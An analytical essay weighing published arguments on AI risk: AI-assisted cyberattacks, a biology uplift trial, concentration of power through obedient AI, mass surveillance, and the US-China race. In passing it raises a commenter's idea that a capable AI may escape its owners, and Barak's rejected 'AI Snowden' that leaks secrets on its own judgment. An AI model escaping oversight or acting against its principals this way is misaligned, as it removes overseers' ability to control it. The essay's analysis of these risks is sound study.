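
People can no longer rely on bad English to spot phishing emails. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, told a panel in 2026 that a year earlier a vigilant reader could still catch them by their misspellings, but that now "all those signals are gone" (Harvard Gazette, *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation*, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor include security training for users among their downstream defences, and that training will need to change.

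The ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions are evidence both for and against relying on downstream defences. *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports that the attackers obtained the personal data of about 67,000 people from institutions that lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. This suggests that ordinary downstream defences would have made the attacks harder, however capable the AI was. But the institutions had not put these defences in place, even though financial institutions have more money and more reason to protect themselves than a hospital does.

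### Who gains from better tools

The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more in a given domain. In computer security, attackers have an advantage because they "only have to win once", as the Harvard computer scientist James Mickens put it, but defenders can search their own systems first and repair what they find. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Google, which added language models to its fuzzing tools. Fuzzing finds flaws by feeding a program unusual input until something breaks.

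*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes an analysis from 2019 by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who asked what happens when both sides invest more. They found that extra investment tends to help attackers when the overall level is low and defenders when it is high. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has N flaws. Attackers find each flaw with probability a, and defenders find and repair each with probability d, independently of one another. The chance that attackers find at least one flaw that the defenders have missed is:

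1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^N

Suppose the program has ten flaws and both sides have the same tools. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attackers' chance of success is about 61%. If better tools raise both figures to 50%, the chance rises to 94%. If both reach 99%, it falls below 10%. Equal access to better AI can therefore make a system less safe for a while before making it much safer. It doesn't help an organisation that fails to keep up, because attackers who find 99% of the flaws are almost certain to get past defenders who repair only half.

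Andreessen is right that the same capabilities serve both attackers and defenders, but who will gain more depends on how far the tools have come, how quickly defenders use them, and whether the number of flaws is limited. There is some evidence that it is. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose code people have tested very thoroughly. *Cybersecurity after Mythos* takes this as a sign that flaws do run out, though some commentators concluded that they never do. The paper's reason is that the model found one such flaw in OpenBSD and not a thousand, as one would expect if each further flaw were harder to find.

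Defenders are finding more flaws than they used to. Microsoft repaired a record 570 in one month and about 620 the next. On his blog Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier calls this a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. In October 2026, AI tools found a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, and many sites went offline while they fixed it. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* uses the case to argue against heavy regulation of AI. But counts of repaired flaws don't show how many of those flaws attackers found first, or how many organisations installed the repairs.

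The attackers' tools have improved quickly too. In spring 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack against a corporate network. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the model could complete all 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours, and that it seemed about as capable as Mythos or slightly less. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach "Critical", the highest level on its own scale of cyber capability. These results make it hard to argue that AI gives attackers only modest help, but they don't show how much damage attackers would do to organisations whose defenders have similar models.

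ARTEX gives a better idea of that. In the fastest cases, the FBI said, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, which leaves little time to respond. However, most of the known attempts seem to have failed. A China-aligned group tried to enter the Microsoft accounts of more than 2,250 organisations that used a backup service from the software company ConnectWise. The security firm Huntress found that the group had compromised at least 162 of them, or about 7%. A Chinese espionage group attacked more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. Both counts of compromised organisations are minimums, since victims often don't know that someone has broken in. Even a 7% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can automate thousands of attempts.

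Narayanan and Kapoor have revised their view in light of this year's progress. In 2025 they wrote that using AI to find software flaws tended to favour defenders, and that restricting it would be counterproductive "unless this offense-defense balance changes". In September 2026, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they accept that more capable agents might plausibly upset the balance. They remain uncertain but call for urgent action. They also admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cyber tasks because they paid too little attention to how uneven its progress is across fields.

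This concession is significant because it concerns the condition they had set for opposing restrictions. They still argue for defences where attacks land, because neither aligning a model nor controlling a company's own agents stops a malicious user. They also argue that most cybercriminals use simple methods and find it harder to make money from a break-in than to break in. If so, better tools for breaking in may not increase crime very much. This is less reassuring about hostile states, which don't need to make money from stealing secrets or shutting down a power grid.

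Past cyberattacks have caused serious losses, but far below the scale of a civilisation. In October 2025 John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI told Transformer that NotPetya, potentially the costliest cyberattack in history, had caused about $10 billion in damage, and that even very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford ethicist, warned in the same article that there is no past record for systems like these and that people may feel safer than they are. Halstead was also speaking before Mythos and GPT-5.5. His figures are a good reason to rank ordinary cybercrime below an existential risk, but a weaker reason to assume that the worst attack of the next decade will resemble past ones.

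### A head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly because it could find and exploit software flaws. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes how Anthropic gave the model to a coalition of companies, called Project Glasswing, hoping they could repair important software before others caught up. According to O’Reilly, Google later gave only governments and "trusted partners" access to a model for finding and repairing flaws.

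This equips defenders by restricting access to powerful AI. That makes it a hard case for Andreessen and for Narayanan and Kapoor, who want stronger defences but distrust such restrictions.

An unauthorised group soon reached Mythos through a contractor, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Narayanan and Kapoor warn of this kind of failure when safety depends on limiting a model to a few users. IDSA's *The Making of a Mythos*, from an Indian defence institute, argues that the programme creates unequal access between countries, and that India needs to update or replace the old systems in its critical infrastructure. It was also unclear at first how much the programme had achieved. Resilient Cyber reported that researchers could directly link it to only one entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, but companies often publish flaws only after repairing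 them, so an early count may miss most of the work.

The case for giving defenders a head start is still strong. In the calculation with ten flaws, if defenders repair 99% of them while attackers can still find only half, the attackers' chance of success falls to about 5%. The defenders skip the stage at which both sides find half and the attackers nearly always win. *Cybersecurity after Mythos* similarly argues that early access gives defenders a big advantage if flaws get steadily harder to find.

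The head start may be short. DeepSeek said that its V4 model, released in spring 2026, was three to six months behind the leading models. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reported a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. Uren took the agencies to believe that nobody could keep powerful offensive AI from malicious users any longer. A month later, AISI published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks, and found that the gap had shrunk during the year (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

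All this supports Andreessen's premise that nobody can keep AI away from bad people for long. But a temporary head start is enough if it lasts longer than the repairs take. A few months may be plenty for a web browser that updates itself, but a few years may be too little for a hospital scanner running software that nobody maintains. The FBI says ARTEX is particularly good at exploiting overlooked and outdated systems.

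Andreessen could accept early access fairly easily, since he mainly objects to governments restricting AI, and Anthropic made this decision itself. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to be widely available for defence, so they could reasonably accept a delay but ask for a much longer list of defenders. The hospital should be on it, or at least someone willing to look after its software.

OpenAI instead released a version of GPT-5.5 to the public and relied on safeguards to block the most dangerous uses. This let more people use the model for defence, but safety then depended on the kind of restrictions that Narayanan and Kapoor consider brittle.

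### One success may be enough

Defenders can recover from a successful phishing attack. Email providers see huge numbers of attacks and learn from the ones that get through, and a clerk who gives away her password can change it. But a terrorist who released a contagious pathogen might need to succeed only once, and nobody could undo the release.

There are also fewer chances to stop a terrorist than a phishing email, which has to get past a filter, a browser, a clerk and a login system. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on controls at the points where someone tries to obtain dangerous materials or orders DNA from a company that screens requests for dangerous sequences. They expect AI to improve this screening. But a terrorist who already has the materials and the skill may meet no further obstacle until people become ill.

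The protection these checks provide depends heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose they stop 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one gets through is about 10% with ten attempts and about 63% with a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a check on DNA orders works equally well against someone who learned from a textbook and someone who learned from a chatbot. But if chatbots allow many more people to try, the same checks will provide less protection, and it would be odd to say that AI had nothing to do with the danger. They could reply that governments should respond by strengthening the checks, which would also help against terrorists who never use AI. That is a good argument about what to fund, but anyone who makes it accepts that AI can change how much protection is needed.

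Experiments can partly measure how much AI helps a beginner. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. From June to August 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with no instructor or written procedure. Their five tasks together represented the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

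The researchers mainly measured whether participants completed three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.759). The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials. People in both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

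The more detailed results are less comforting. In the group with language models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.74, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

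This is decent evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a capable model does not automatically make its user capable. Lack of laboratory skill was an obstacle that information alone did not remove. The five people who succeeded with only the internet also lend some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison between AI and the internet. But their success also means that a few beginners could do this work within eight weeks without any AI, which is not altogether reassuring.

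The trial can't settle the matter. Only nine people completed the central tasks, far too few to rule out a substantial benefit from AI. The models were from mid-2025, and newer ones may give better advice. Hong and colleagues studied beginners working alone, so the results are weak evidence about a trained biologist or a state laboratory. They also supplied the equipment and materials, so the trial did not test the downstream checks that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. A terrorist would have to get past those checks, but might have more time than the trial's eight weeks.

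Model refusals seem more worthwhile here than for phishing. Far fewer people have a good reason to ask how to make a virus more contagious than to ask for a polite email about an invoice, which almost any office worker might need. A developer could refuse requests about viruses like this, or answer them only for verified researchers, with fairly little inconvenience to everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor would correctly point out that a determined attacker could turn to an open-weight model, so refusals can't replace screening. But when there are only one or two other checks, an extra one is valuable even if it is unreliable.

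A head start would also be less useful against pathogens than against software flaws. A browser company can send a fix to millions of computers within days of finding a flaw. If an AI identified a dangerous pathogen, someone would still have to develop a vaccine, test it and persuade people to take it.

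## Power gathered by those who control obedient AI

Some defences against misuse need someone to decide who may use the best AI. Anthropic, for example, chose which companies received Mythos. In his essay for the 2023 debate, Pope worries about what people in that position could do with powerful AI that reliably obeys them. He fears centralisation, his term for a few states, firms or individuals gaining control over everyone else and the resources they need.

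### How money could buy loyalty

Pope's first premise is that AI is easier to control than people are, largely for the reasons he and Belrose later gave in their joint essay. An employer can persuade, pay or threaten a worker, but the worker remembers each attempt, whereas a developer can reset an AI after each one. Employers aren't allowed to put electrodes in an employee's brain to make him more devoted, but AI researchers routinely do something similar to their models.

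Pope expects this difference to grow because research on controlling AI is cheap and its results can be reused many times. Spending $50 million on a process that made one human perfectly obedient would be a poor investment, but the same process for an AI would work on every copy.

Pope's second premise is that AI development favours large, rich organisations. Models improve with more computing power and data, so having a lot of money is one of the best ways to build a very capable system. He thinks this is why OpenAI stopped being a pure non-profit, and he expected a handful of large organisations to stay ahead.

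If both premises are true, money can buy what Pope calls "extremely loyal intelligence". A billionaire can already hire thousands of people, but each of them can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or resign. They are also about as clever as anyone else, because people naturally have roughly similar intelligence, whatever their wealth. Pope thinks our society depends on this rough equality more than we notice. Without it, societies could become more centralised than any in history, and he thinks that past some point they probably wouldn't recover.

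The last step is the weakest, since Pope doesn't say where that point is and says little about why recovery would fail. A commenter on his essay also objected to his first premise, arguing that if AI is easy to control, a capable AI will easily control itself, and so may escape its owners sooner. Pope agreed that AI would be better than people at controlling AI, but he saw this as one more reason to expect centralisation.

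A commenter on another essay suggested a further reason. Large organisations waste a lot of effort getting their staff to work together. Copies of a single AI might coordinate with much less effort, so one owner could profitably run a far bigger part of the economy.

### Reading everyone's messages

Pope's first example is a government that uses AI to read its citizens' private communications and decide whom to imprison. He thought GPT-4, the leading model when he wrote, was already good enough to detect forbidden opinions. Collecting the messages and building the computer systems to process them would be harder.

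AI could make it affordable for a government to read every message its citizens write. As a rough calculation, suppose a country has 50 million people who each write 2,000 words of messages a day, or 100 billion words in total. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the government would need more than 800,000 full-time readers, plus people to monitor them. If an AI could do the work for a dollar per million words, it would cost about $37 million a year, which almost any government could afford.

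Some governments already do a version of this with cameras. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, Vitalik Buterin said that the Russian authorities let a protest go ahead, use facial recognition to identify the participants, and arrest them days or weeks later. Buterin, who was born in Russia, created the blockchain Ethereum and writes about technology and government. His example is good evidence for Pope's fear, because automation has replaced much of the labour of finding dissidents. It doesn't show that AI can judge their opinions accurately, but a government that wants people to be afraid may not care much about accuracy.

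The ability to watch people does not always lead to oppression, however. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, wonders why Apple, Google and Microsoft aren't much worse, given that they know far more about him than the East German secret police knew about East Germans. He is only partly convinced by the usual answers, such as that companies can't imprison anyone and that customers can leave. Laws and competition are probably part of the explanation, and a government that controls the courts can escape both.

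Pope's second example is manipulation tailored to one person. An attacker would first build a "proxy", an AI model that imitates how the target learns and changes her mind. He would then search for a sequence of inputs that gives the proxy the beliefs he wants. Finally, he would expose the target to the same sequence, for example through the articles she sees and the people who contact her.

This is much more speculative. Pope doubted that any language model of the time could act as such a proxy, though he thought this was because nobody had designed one to do so. He based the idea on attacks that researchers develop on one language model and then use successfully on another. But two language models have a lot in common, and Pope acknowledged that those attacks work on a model that has stopped learning, while a person keeps learning. A small error in the proxy could also grow with every step.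 Still, an attacker who can measure success, for instance by whether the target votes or buys as he wants, can keep improving his method. The goal of an AI that protects the target from manipulation is harder to define, since changing your mind is often the right response to a good argument.

### Whether cheap AI spreads power

Pope takes very seriously a counterargument from the writer Noah Smith, who pointed out that running an AI costs far less than training it, so many people can cheaply use a skill once a model has learned it. If a company spends $1 billion on training and 100 million people use the model, the training costs $10 per person. A tenant who could never afford a lawyer can then get decent legal advice, and a rich landlord loses some of his advantage. Pope expects this to be one of the main things that slow centralisation down.

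There is evidence for it. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard University and OpenAI, notes in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that nearly a billion people use ChatGPT. If DeepSeek's estimate is right, open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones. Pope's prediction that a few organisations would lead still looks right, but their lead is shorter than his argument might suggest.

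It is less clear that a short lead prevents a concentration of power, partly because low prices help censors as well as tenants. If the price of reading messages fell by 90%, the imaginary government described above would pay less than $4 million a year.

Having the same model also doesn't give people the same power, because the rich can run many more copies of it. A student with a laptop may run one copy of an open-weight model, while a state with large data centres runs ten million. In *All Watched Over* (2026), Barak contrasts this with the 1970s, when hobbyists ended the dominance of large computer companies because computers were becoming small and cheap. Leading AI systems are getting bigger, and he thinks the few who can afford them might capture all the economic value they generate. He worries that concentration of power could be the "default path", though he doesn't think it is inevitable.

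Buterin gives a reason why even a constant delay might matter more over time. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the leader and a follower stays the same. If growth itself speeds up, the ratio increases. Suppose capability doubles every T months and a follower is L months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of:

2^(L/T)

If a follower is six months behind and capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubles every three months, the same delay makes the leader four times as capable, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. Nobody can measure capability well enough to make these numbers precise, and a follower may catch up simply by copying. But the same delay can mean very different gaps in capability, so Pope's worry becomes much more serious if the forecasters who expect a fast takeoff are right.

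The biggest challenge to Pope's counterargument from 2026 may be that companies now keep some capabilities from the public. Mythos and Google's model for finding software flaws went only to chosen users, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. All three decisions had sensible safety reasons. But a capability doesn't spread if its owner won't sell it, however cheap it is to run. Pope wrote that rules that create lasting inequality in access to the best AI pose some of the greatest risks of centralisation, and a company's own policy could have the same effect.

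### Why easy alignment makes the danger greater

Misaligned AI would be a poor tool for a dictator because he couldn't be sure it would obey him. Solving alignment would remove this problem for him as well as for everyone else.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone who controls powerful, obedient AI will use it to seize a country. If there is a 50% chance that AI will be obedient, the overall risk is 5%. If alignment is as easy as Belrose and Pope believe, and the chance of obedience is 99%, the risk nearly doubles to 9.9%. It probably rises by more than that, since people are more likely to attempt a coup with forces they trust. The total danger from AI may still fall, because catastrophic misalignment becomes much less likely, but most of the remaining danger comes from people.

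One optimist, who took part in the online group around Belrose and Pope's website, first put his probability of doom below 5% and said that most of his uncertainty now came from governance and misuse. About a year later he gave a figure closer to 20%. He explained that the first time he had probably been thinking only of extinction, while the new figure also covered outcomes such as stable totalitarianism.

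Buterin and Barak also help to explain why a society might not recover, a question Pope leaves open. Even dictators have needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. In passages that Nielsen quotes from the 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", Buterin imagines a dictator who gets drunk at 10 p.m., loses his temper with people on Twitter at 11, and has a robot army across the border by midnight. With human soldiers, somebody would have had time to object. Barak's example is a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter". If a government told its human tax officials to ruin its political opponents, some would leak the order or resign, but AI officials who did exactly what they were told would not.

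This is a strong argument about one way tyrannies end. They also end because they lose wars, run out of money or have no agreed successor, and obedient AI might not prevent any of these. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that armies and tax offices adopt new technology slowly, so there should be time to write laws before AI replaces every official who might refuse an order. Barak is less hopeful, because he thinks legislatures and courts have been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI.

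### Whether to rely on the AI's conscience

Developers could train AI to refuse to help with a seizure of power. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, has a section on this. Barak likes the intention but thinks this approach is "doomed to fail" as the main defence.

He has several reasons. He thinks Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance improved civil liberties, yet he wouldn't want an "AI Snowden" that decides for itself when to publish state secrets. An AI also lacks the context to recognise a power grab. In a classified facility it sees only what its users show it, and it can't go home, read the news and talk to a neighbour as a human official can. Armies will want systems that follow clear rules, so he expects pressure on developers to supply versions that refuse less.

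Barak's objection is convincing about leaks but weaker about refusals. A soldier doesn't need to understand the whole political situation to know he shouldn't fire on a peaceful crowd, and an AI could follow a rule like that without any authority to act on its own. But the protection depends on who sets the rule. If the government can order a version of the AI without it, the rule protects people only from those who have to use the ordinary version.

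Pope would rely on laws. He suggests a "right to refuse simulation", which would make it illegal to build a proxy of someone without their consent, and would ban governments from using AI for mass censorship or control. He would also prevent lasting, extreme differences between the AI available to the public and the AI available to the wealthy, political elites and security services. These aims are sensible, but the first two would be hard to enforce because both abuses can happen in secret and the government responsible for enforcement may be the likeliest offender.

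Barak's answer is to give strong AI to the people whose job is to check the government. An AI auditor can read every document that officials hoped to hide, and its owners can let it see more secrets than they would show a human because they can erase its memory afterwards. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, similarly suggested in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that several branches of government should have the best AI systems.

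This is probably the most useful of these proposals, since it uses obedient AI against the people Pope is worried about. But it works only if someone can act on what the auditor finds, and a better model will not make a legislature independent if it already does whatever the president wants.

### How Barak and Buterin order the dangers

Barak calls himself an optimist. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, and he believes that when current models fail at tasks, they are not secretly pursuing aims of their own. He still lists five kinds of ways AI could go very badly for the United States or humanity: catastrophic misuse, catastrophic misalignment, concentration of power in a few people, a shift of power towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess".

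He emphasises concentration of power most, writing that he is "particularly concerned" about it, but he doesn't consider it the most likely danger. He guesses that if things go badly, it will be through a hot mess, in which many smaller failures combine and no single cause explains the result. He may emphasise concentration of power partly because many people's plans for avoiding the other dangers would make it worse.

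The two also overlap. In his example of a hot mess, job losses turn the public against AI, data centre construction slows, and companies keep their scarce computing power for their richest customers. After a terrorist attack, the government restricts new models to the AI companies and national security, and a secret international arms race follows. Concentrated access to AI is one of the steps toward disaster, even though nobody set out to seize power.

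Barak argues for making the best models widely available, which is also how his employer, OpenAI, makes money. He stresses that his views aren't the company's, but the caution about Andreessen's investments applies to him too.

Buterin is harder to place, because he takes extinction more seriously than any of the optimists do. Fortune (2023) described "My techno-optimism" as a response to a manifesto by Andreessen. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but makes an exception for AI, which he thinks might replace humans as the most powerful species. He calls extinction "(almost) the worst possible way" for AI to go wrong. In the 2024 interview he put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at 8% or 9%, slightly lower than his estimate the year before.

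He also returns to the danger of concentrated power. In 2023 he feared that the tools that let 500 employees serve over a hundred million customers would also let a "5-person board" rule a country. In the interview he said he takes seriously both the case that AI will kill everyone and the case that it will create a totalitarian world government. He gave no probability for a totalitarian world government. He seems to consider extinction worse, but he hasn't said which is more likely.

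Buterin wrote more about power in his later work. At the end of 2025 he published "Balance of power", which, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies*, describes the state, corporations and an uncontrolled civil society as three forces that people need but fear. According to Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*, he argues that economies of scale now grow faster than the forces that used to balance them, and that governments should require the spread of technology. In February 2026, according to Erdscribe's summary, he set out two aims for AI. The first is that people keep their freedom, with neither AI nor a human elite permanently taking their power away. The second is that the world does not "blow up", whether through rogue superintelligence or because attackers outpace defenders.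 Nothing suggests that he now thinks extinction matters less, although he lists freedom first.

### Whether protection from misuse needs a ruler

Belrose weakly expects defence to prevail over rogue AI "mainly through centralization-of-power effects". She probably means that a few large actors with most of the computing power could overwhelm a rogue system or a terrorist using a downloaded model. Barak similarly says that many situations would favour the defence if good actors had far more computing power than bad ones.

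This could well work against terrorists, but it assumes that the large actors are good and will stay good. If Pope is right that extreme centralisation can be permanent, Belrose's defence removes one danger by accepting a greater chance of another that society couldn't undo. She could reply that power can become more centralised and still fall well short of dictatorship, and that ten powerful states and companies could defeat a rogue AI without any one of them ruling the rest. That is fair if the ten stay roughly equal, but Buterin doubts that they would if AI progress accelerated.

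Buterin's answer is to favour defences that don't need a central authority, an approach he calls d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Bitcoinist quotes his wish for technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". His examples include open-source air monitoring and quickly updated vaccines. A vaccine protects people from an engineered virus without giving anyone the power to read their messages. Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's downstream defences have the same advantage. For example, a hospital that repairs its software becomes safer without giving anyone else control over it.

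Buterin seems to accept that such defences may not arrive in time. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) discusses liability rules and then a global "soft pause" button for industrial-scale AI hardware. Somebody would have to operate that button, so even a committed opponent of central control allows for some of it when the alternative might be extinction.

Barak's plan for releasing powerful models safely involves a similar compromise. AI monitors would read what users do and report signs of dangers such as a biological weapon, under strict rules and with no human access to the data. He thinks a North Korean intelligence officer would worry much more about being detected than about a chatbot's refusal. But Pope's imaginary government would also need an AI that reads everyone's requests and reports the dangerous ones. The two systems differ in what the monitor may report and who can change its instructions.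 Barak knows that privacy is one of the best protections against totalitarianism, and he wants the rules to be narrow. They would have to stay narrow after the first serious attack, when a frightened public would probably want them broadened.

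## Authoritarian rivals and the race with China

Pope's fears about obedient AI apply to any government, including the American one, while Andreessen mostly fears China's. In the a16z essay, he ranks the danger that China "wins global AI dominance" above every other risk of AI. His plan, which ends with "We win, they lose" (quoted in Fortune, 2023), is to compete as hard as possible, a strategy he credits to Ronald Reagan in the Cold War.

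Andreessen gives China only a few paragraphs. His argument seems to be:

1. The Chinese Communist Party wants AI so that it can control people.
2. It intends to spread this use of AI to other countries.
3. The country that leads in AI will set the terms on which everyone else uses it.
4. A country takes the lead by developing and adopting AI quickly at home.

He concludes that the West should build AI and push it into the economy as fast as it can. His argument depends on the third premise, though he never states it. Without it, a Chinese lead might matter a great deal to people in China but not change life anywhere else.

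The first premise is overstated. Andreessen writes that Beijing sees AI as a means of control, "full stop", although companies such as Alibaba also build it to make money. But his argument works just as well if control is only one of the party's aims, and it is hard to deny that it is one. He also has some support for the second premise. In a July 2023 interview reported by Fortune (2023), he said that China has world-leading makers of AI security cameras, and that many countries already run their 5G phone networks on Chinese equipment. He described the sales pitch to a foreign president as "if you install our stuff you'll be able to better control your population", which would appeal to many presidents.

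### What China would win

"Dominance" could mean at least three things. China might sell surveillance systems to other governments, its companies might supply most of the world's AI, or its armed forces might become stronger than America's. Andreessen doesn't distinguish between these, and doing so weakens his argument.

Most of his evidence concerns surveillance. But a president doesn't need the best AI in the world to watch his citizens. Pope thought GPT-4 was already good enough in 2023 to pick out forbidden opinions, and many cheaper models have since overtaken it. The president could therefore buy what he wants from China even if American models were five years ahead. An American company could win the contract by offering the same service, but then America would be exporting the surveillance.

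Andreessen could reply that countries that buy American networks and software are less likely to end up with Chinese cameras. This is an argument about market share, and Anne Neuberger, head of global affairs at his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, now describes the contest in the same way. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *What Winning the AI Race Really Means*, she argues that winning depends on whether the world chooses to use your technology, and not only on who has the best model. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan comes close to stating Andreessen's missing premise. According to American Global Strategies (2026), the plan holds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. The plan's sentence does not explain how the first leads to the others.

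How much power a supplier gets depends on how it delivers the AI. If a ministry in Kenya uses a chatbot that runs on a Chinese company's computers, the company may be able to read the ministry's questions, change the answers or cut off the service. This is roughly what Andreessen means when he calls Chinese apps front ends to a "centralized command and control AI". If the ministry downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the company can do none of these things. But the company may still have trained the model to avoid certain subjects, so a school that used it to teach history might get Beijing's account of 1989. This influence is worth worrying about, but it falls far short of dominance. If Chinese suppliers gain no influence of this kind, losing customers to them is a commercial loss, which would hurt American investors (including Andreessen) more than anyone's freedom.

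A much stronger Chinese army could threaten the West's own freedom, whatever technology Western governments chose to buy. To justify ranking China above every other danger, Andreessen needs to show that AI could give China such an army, or an economic lead large enough to turn into military power. He says almost nothing about either in his essay. China's camera sales are evidence of what its government would like to do with power, but they don't show that AI will soon give it enough to threaten the West.

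What a government means by "winning" against China also affects whether it should allow chip exports. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, who works at Anthropic, distinguishes between races to build the most advanced models, to spread AI around the world and to adopt it at home. He thinks the first depends on power, talent and chips, and he expects hardware to remain America's advantage for several years, so he wants to restrict chip exports. An official who cared mainly about market share might prefer to sell chips to as many countries as possible. Washington Examiner's *America won’t win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026) argues that America's lead depends on whether other countries keep building on its technology. But Chhabra thinks export controls help with the global race too, so people's views on exports don't depend only on which race they care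 about.

American policy has changed. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said that the Biden administration had tried to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips and AI, and called the reversal of this policy very significant. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such controls for another reason. They consider the controls a form of nonproliferation, policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, and doubt that anyone can enforce it for long against a wealthy state.

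### Whether speed at home decides it

America's lead seems to come from money and chips as well as haste. Brookings reports that American models are clearly ahead on most benchmarks, and that Chinese companies are short of computing power because of export controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. If money and chips explain much of the lead, a safety test that delays an American model by a few weeks probably won't put China ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a similar case, and concludes that safety measures affect the race too little for anyone to be sure which side they help.

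Chinese companies offer models that anyone can download and that are not far behind the best. DeepSeek, for example, claimed that V4 trailed the leading models by only a few months. So even if America has the best model, a foreign company that wants to run a strong one on its own computers may well choose a Chinese one. Criminals have also chosen Chinese models. The FBI found that most users of the hacking tool ARTEX connected it to them.

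This is a problem for anyone who wants to win by moving fast, because American companies could develop closed models faster and still lose customers who want a free one. The techno-optimists at least have an answer, because they want America to release open models too. The summary of a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), a podcast with the White House official then in charge of AI policy, calls open source "America's secret weapon".

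Andreessen's advice to spread AI through the economy is better supported. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he warns that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, such as regulation and a lack of infrastructure. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, citing Jeffrey Ding's finding that countries differ greatly in how well they spread inventions through their economies, and that this has a major effect on their power. Narayanan and Kapoor would help AI spread by improving the electricity grid, training workers and publishing government data, none of which requires a country to accept more accidents.

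### Why nuclear power had no arms race

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that rivalry between countries gives governments much reason to neglect safety. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they define an AI arms race as a contest in which competitors deploy increasingly powerful AI without adequate oversight, so that reckless competitors drive out careful ones. Companies have often competed this way, and the essay cites American steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants, where owners could save money on safety while their customers and workers suffered the harm from accidents. Regulation ended such races by making the owners bear more of the cost.

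A country that adopts AI carelessly can't shift the harm to other countries so easily. If China let hospitals use an untested diagnostic program, most of the victims would be Chinese patients, and it is hard to see why America would then feel it had to endanger its own patients.

The superpowers raced to build nuclear weapons because each feared the other's, but there was no equivalent race in nuclear power. Accidents at a power station mostly hurt people nearby, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the resulting backlash severely held back the industry in many countries. This suggests a government that rushed to adopt AI might end up with less of it than a cautious rival if a disaster turned the public against the technology.

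A simple calculation shows what their argument depends on. Suppose that skipping safety checks would earn a company or a country a benefit of 10, and that the accidents would do harm worth 50. A company that bears only 10% of the harm pays 5 and comes out ahead. A country that bears 90% pays 45 and does not. In general, skipping the checks pays if

G > sH

where G is the benefit, H is the total harm and s is the share of the harm that falls on whoever skips the checks.

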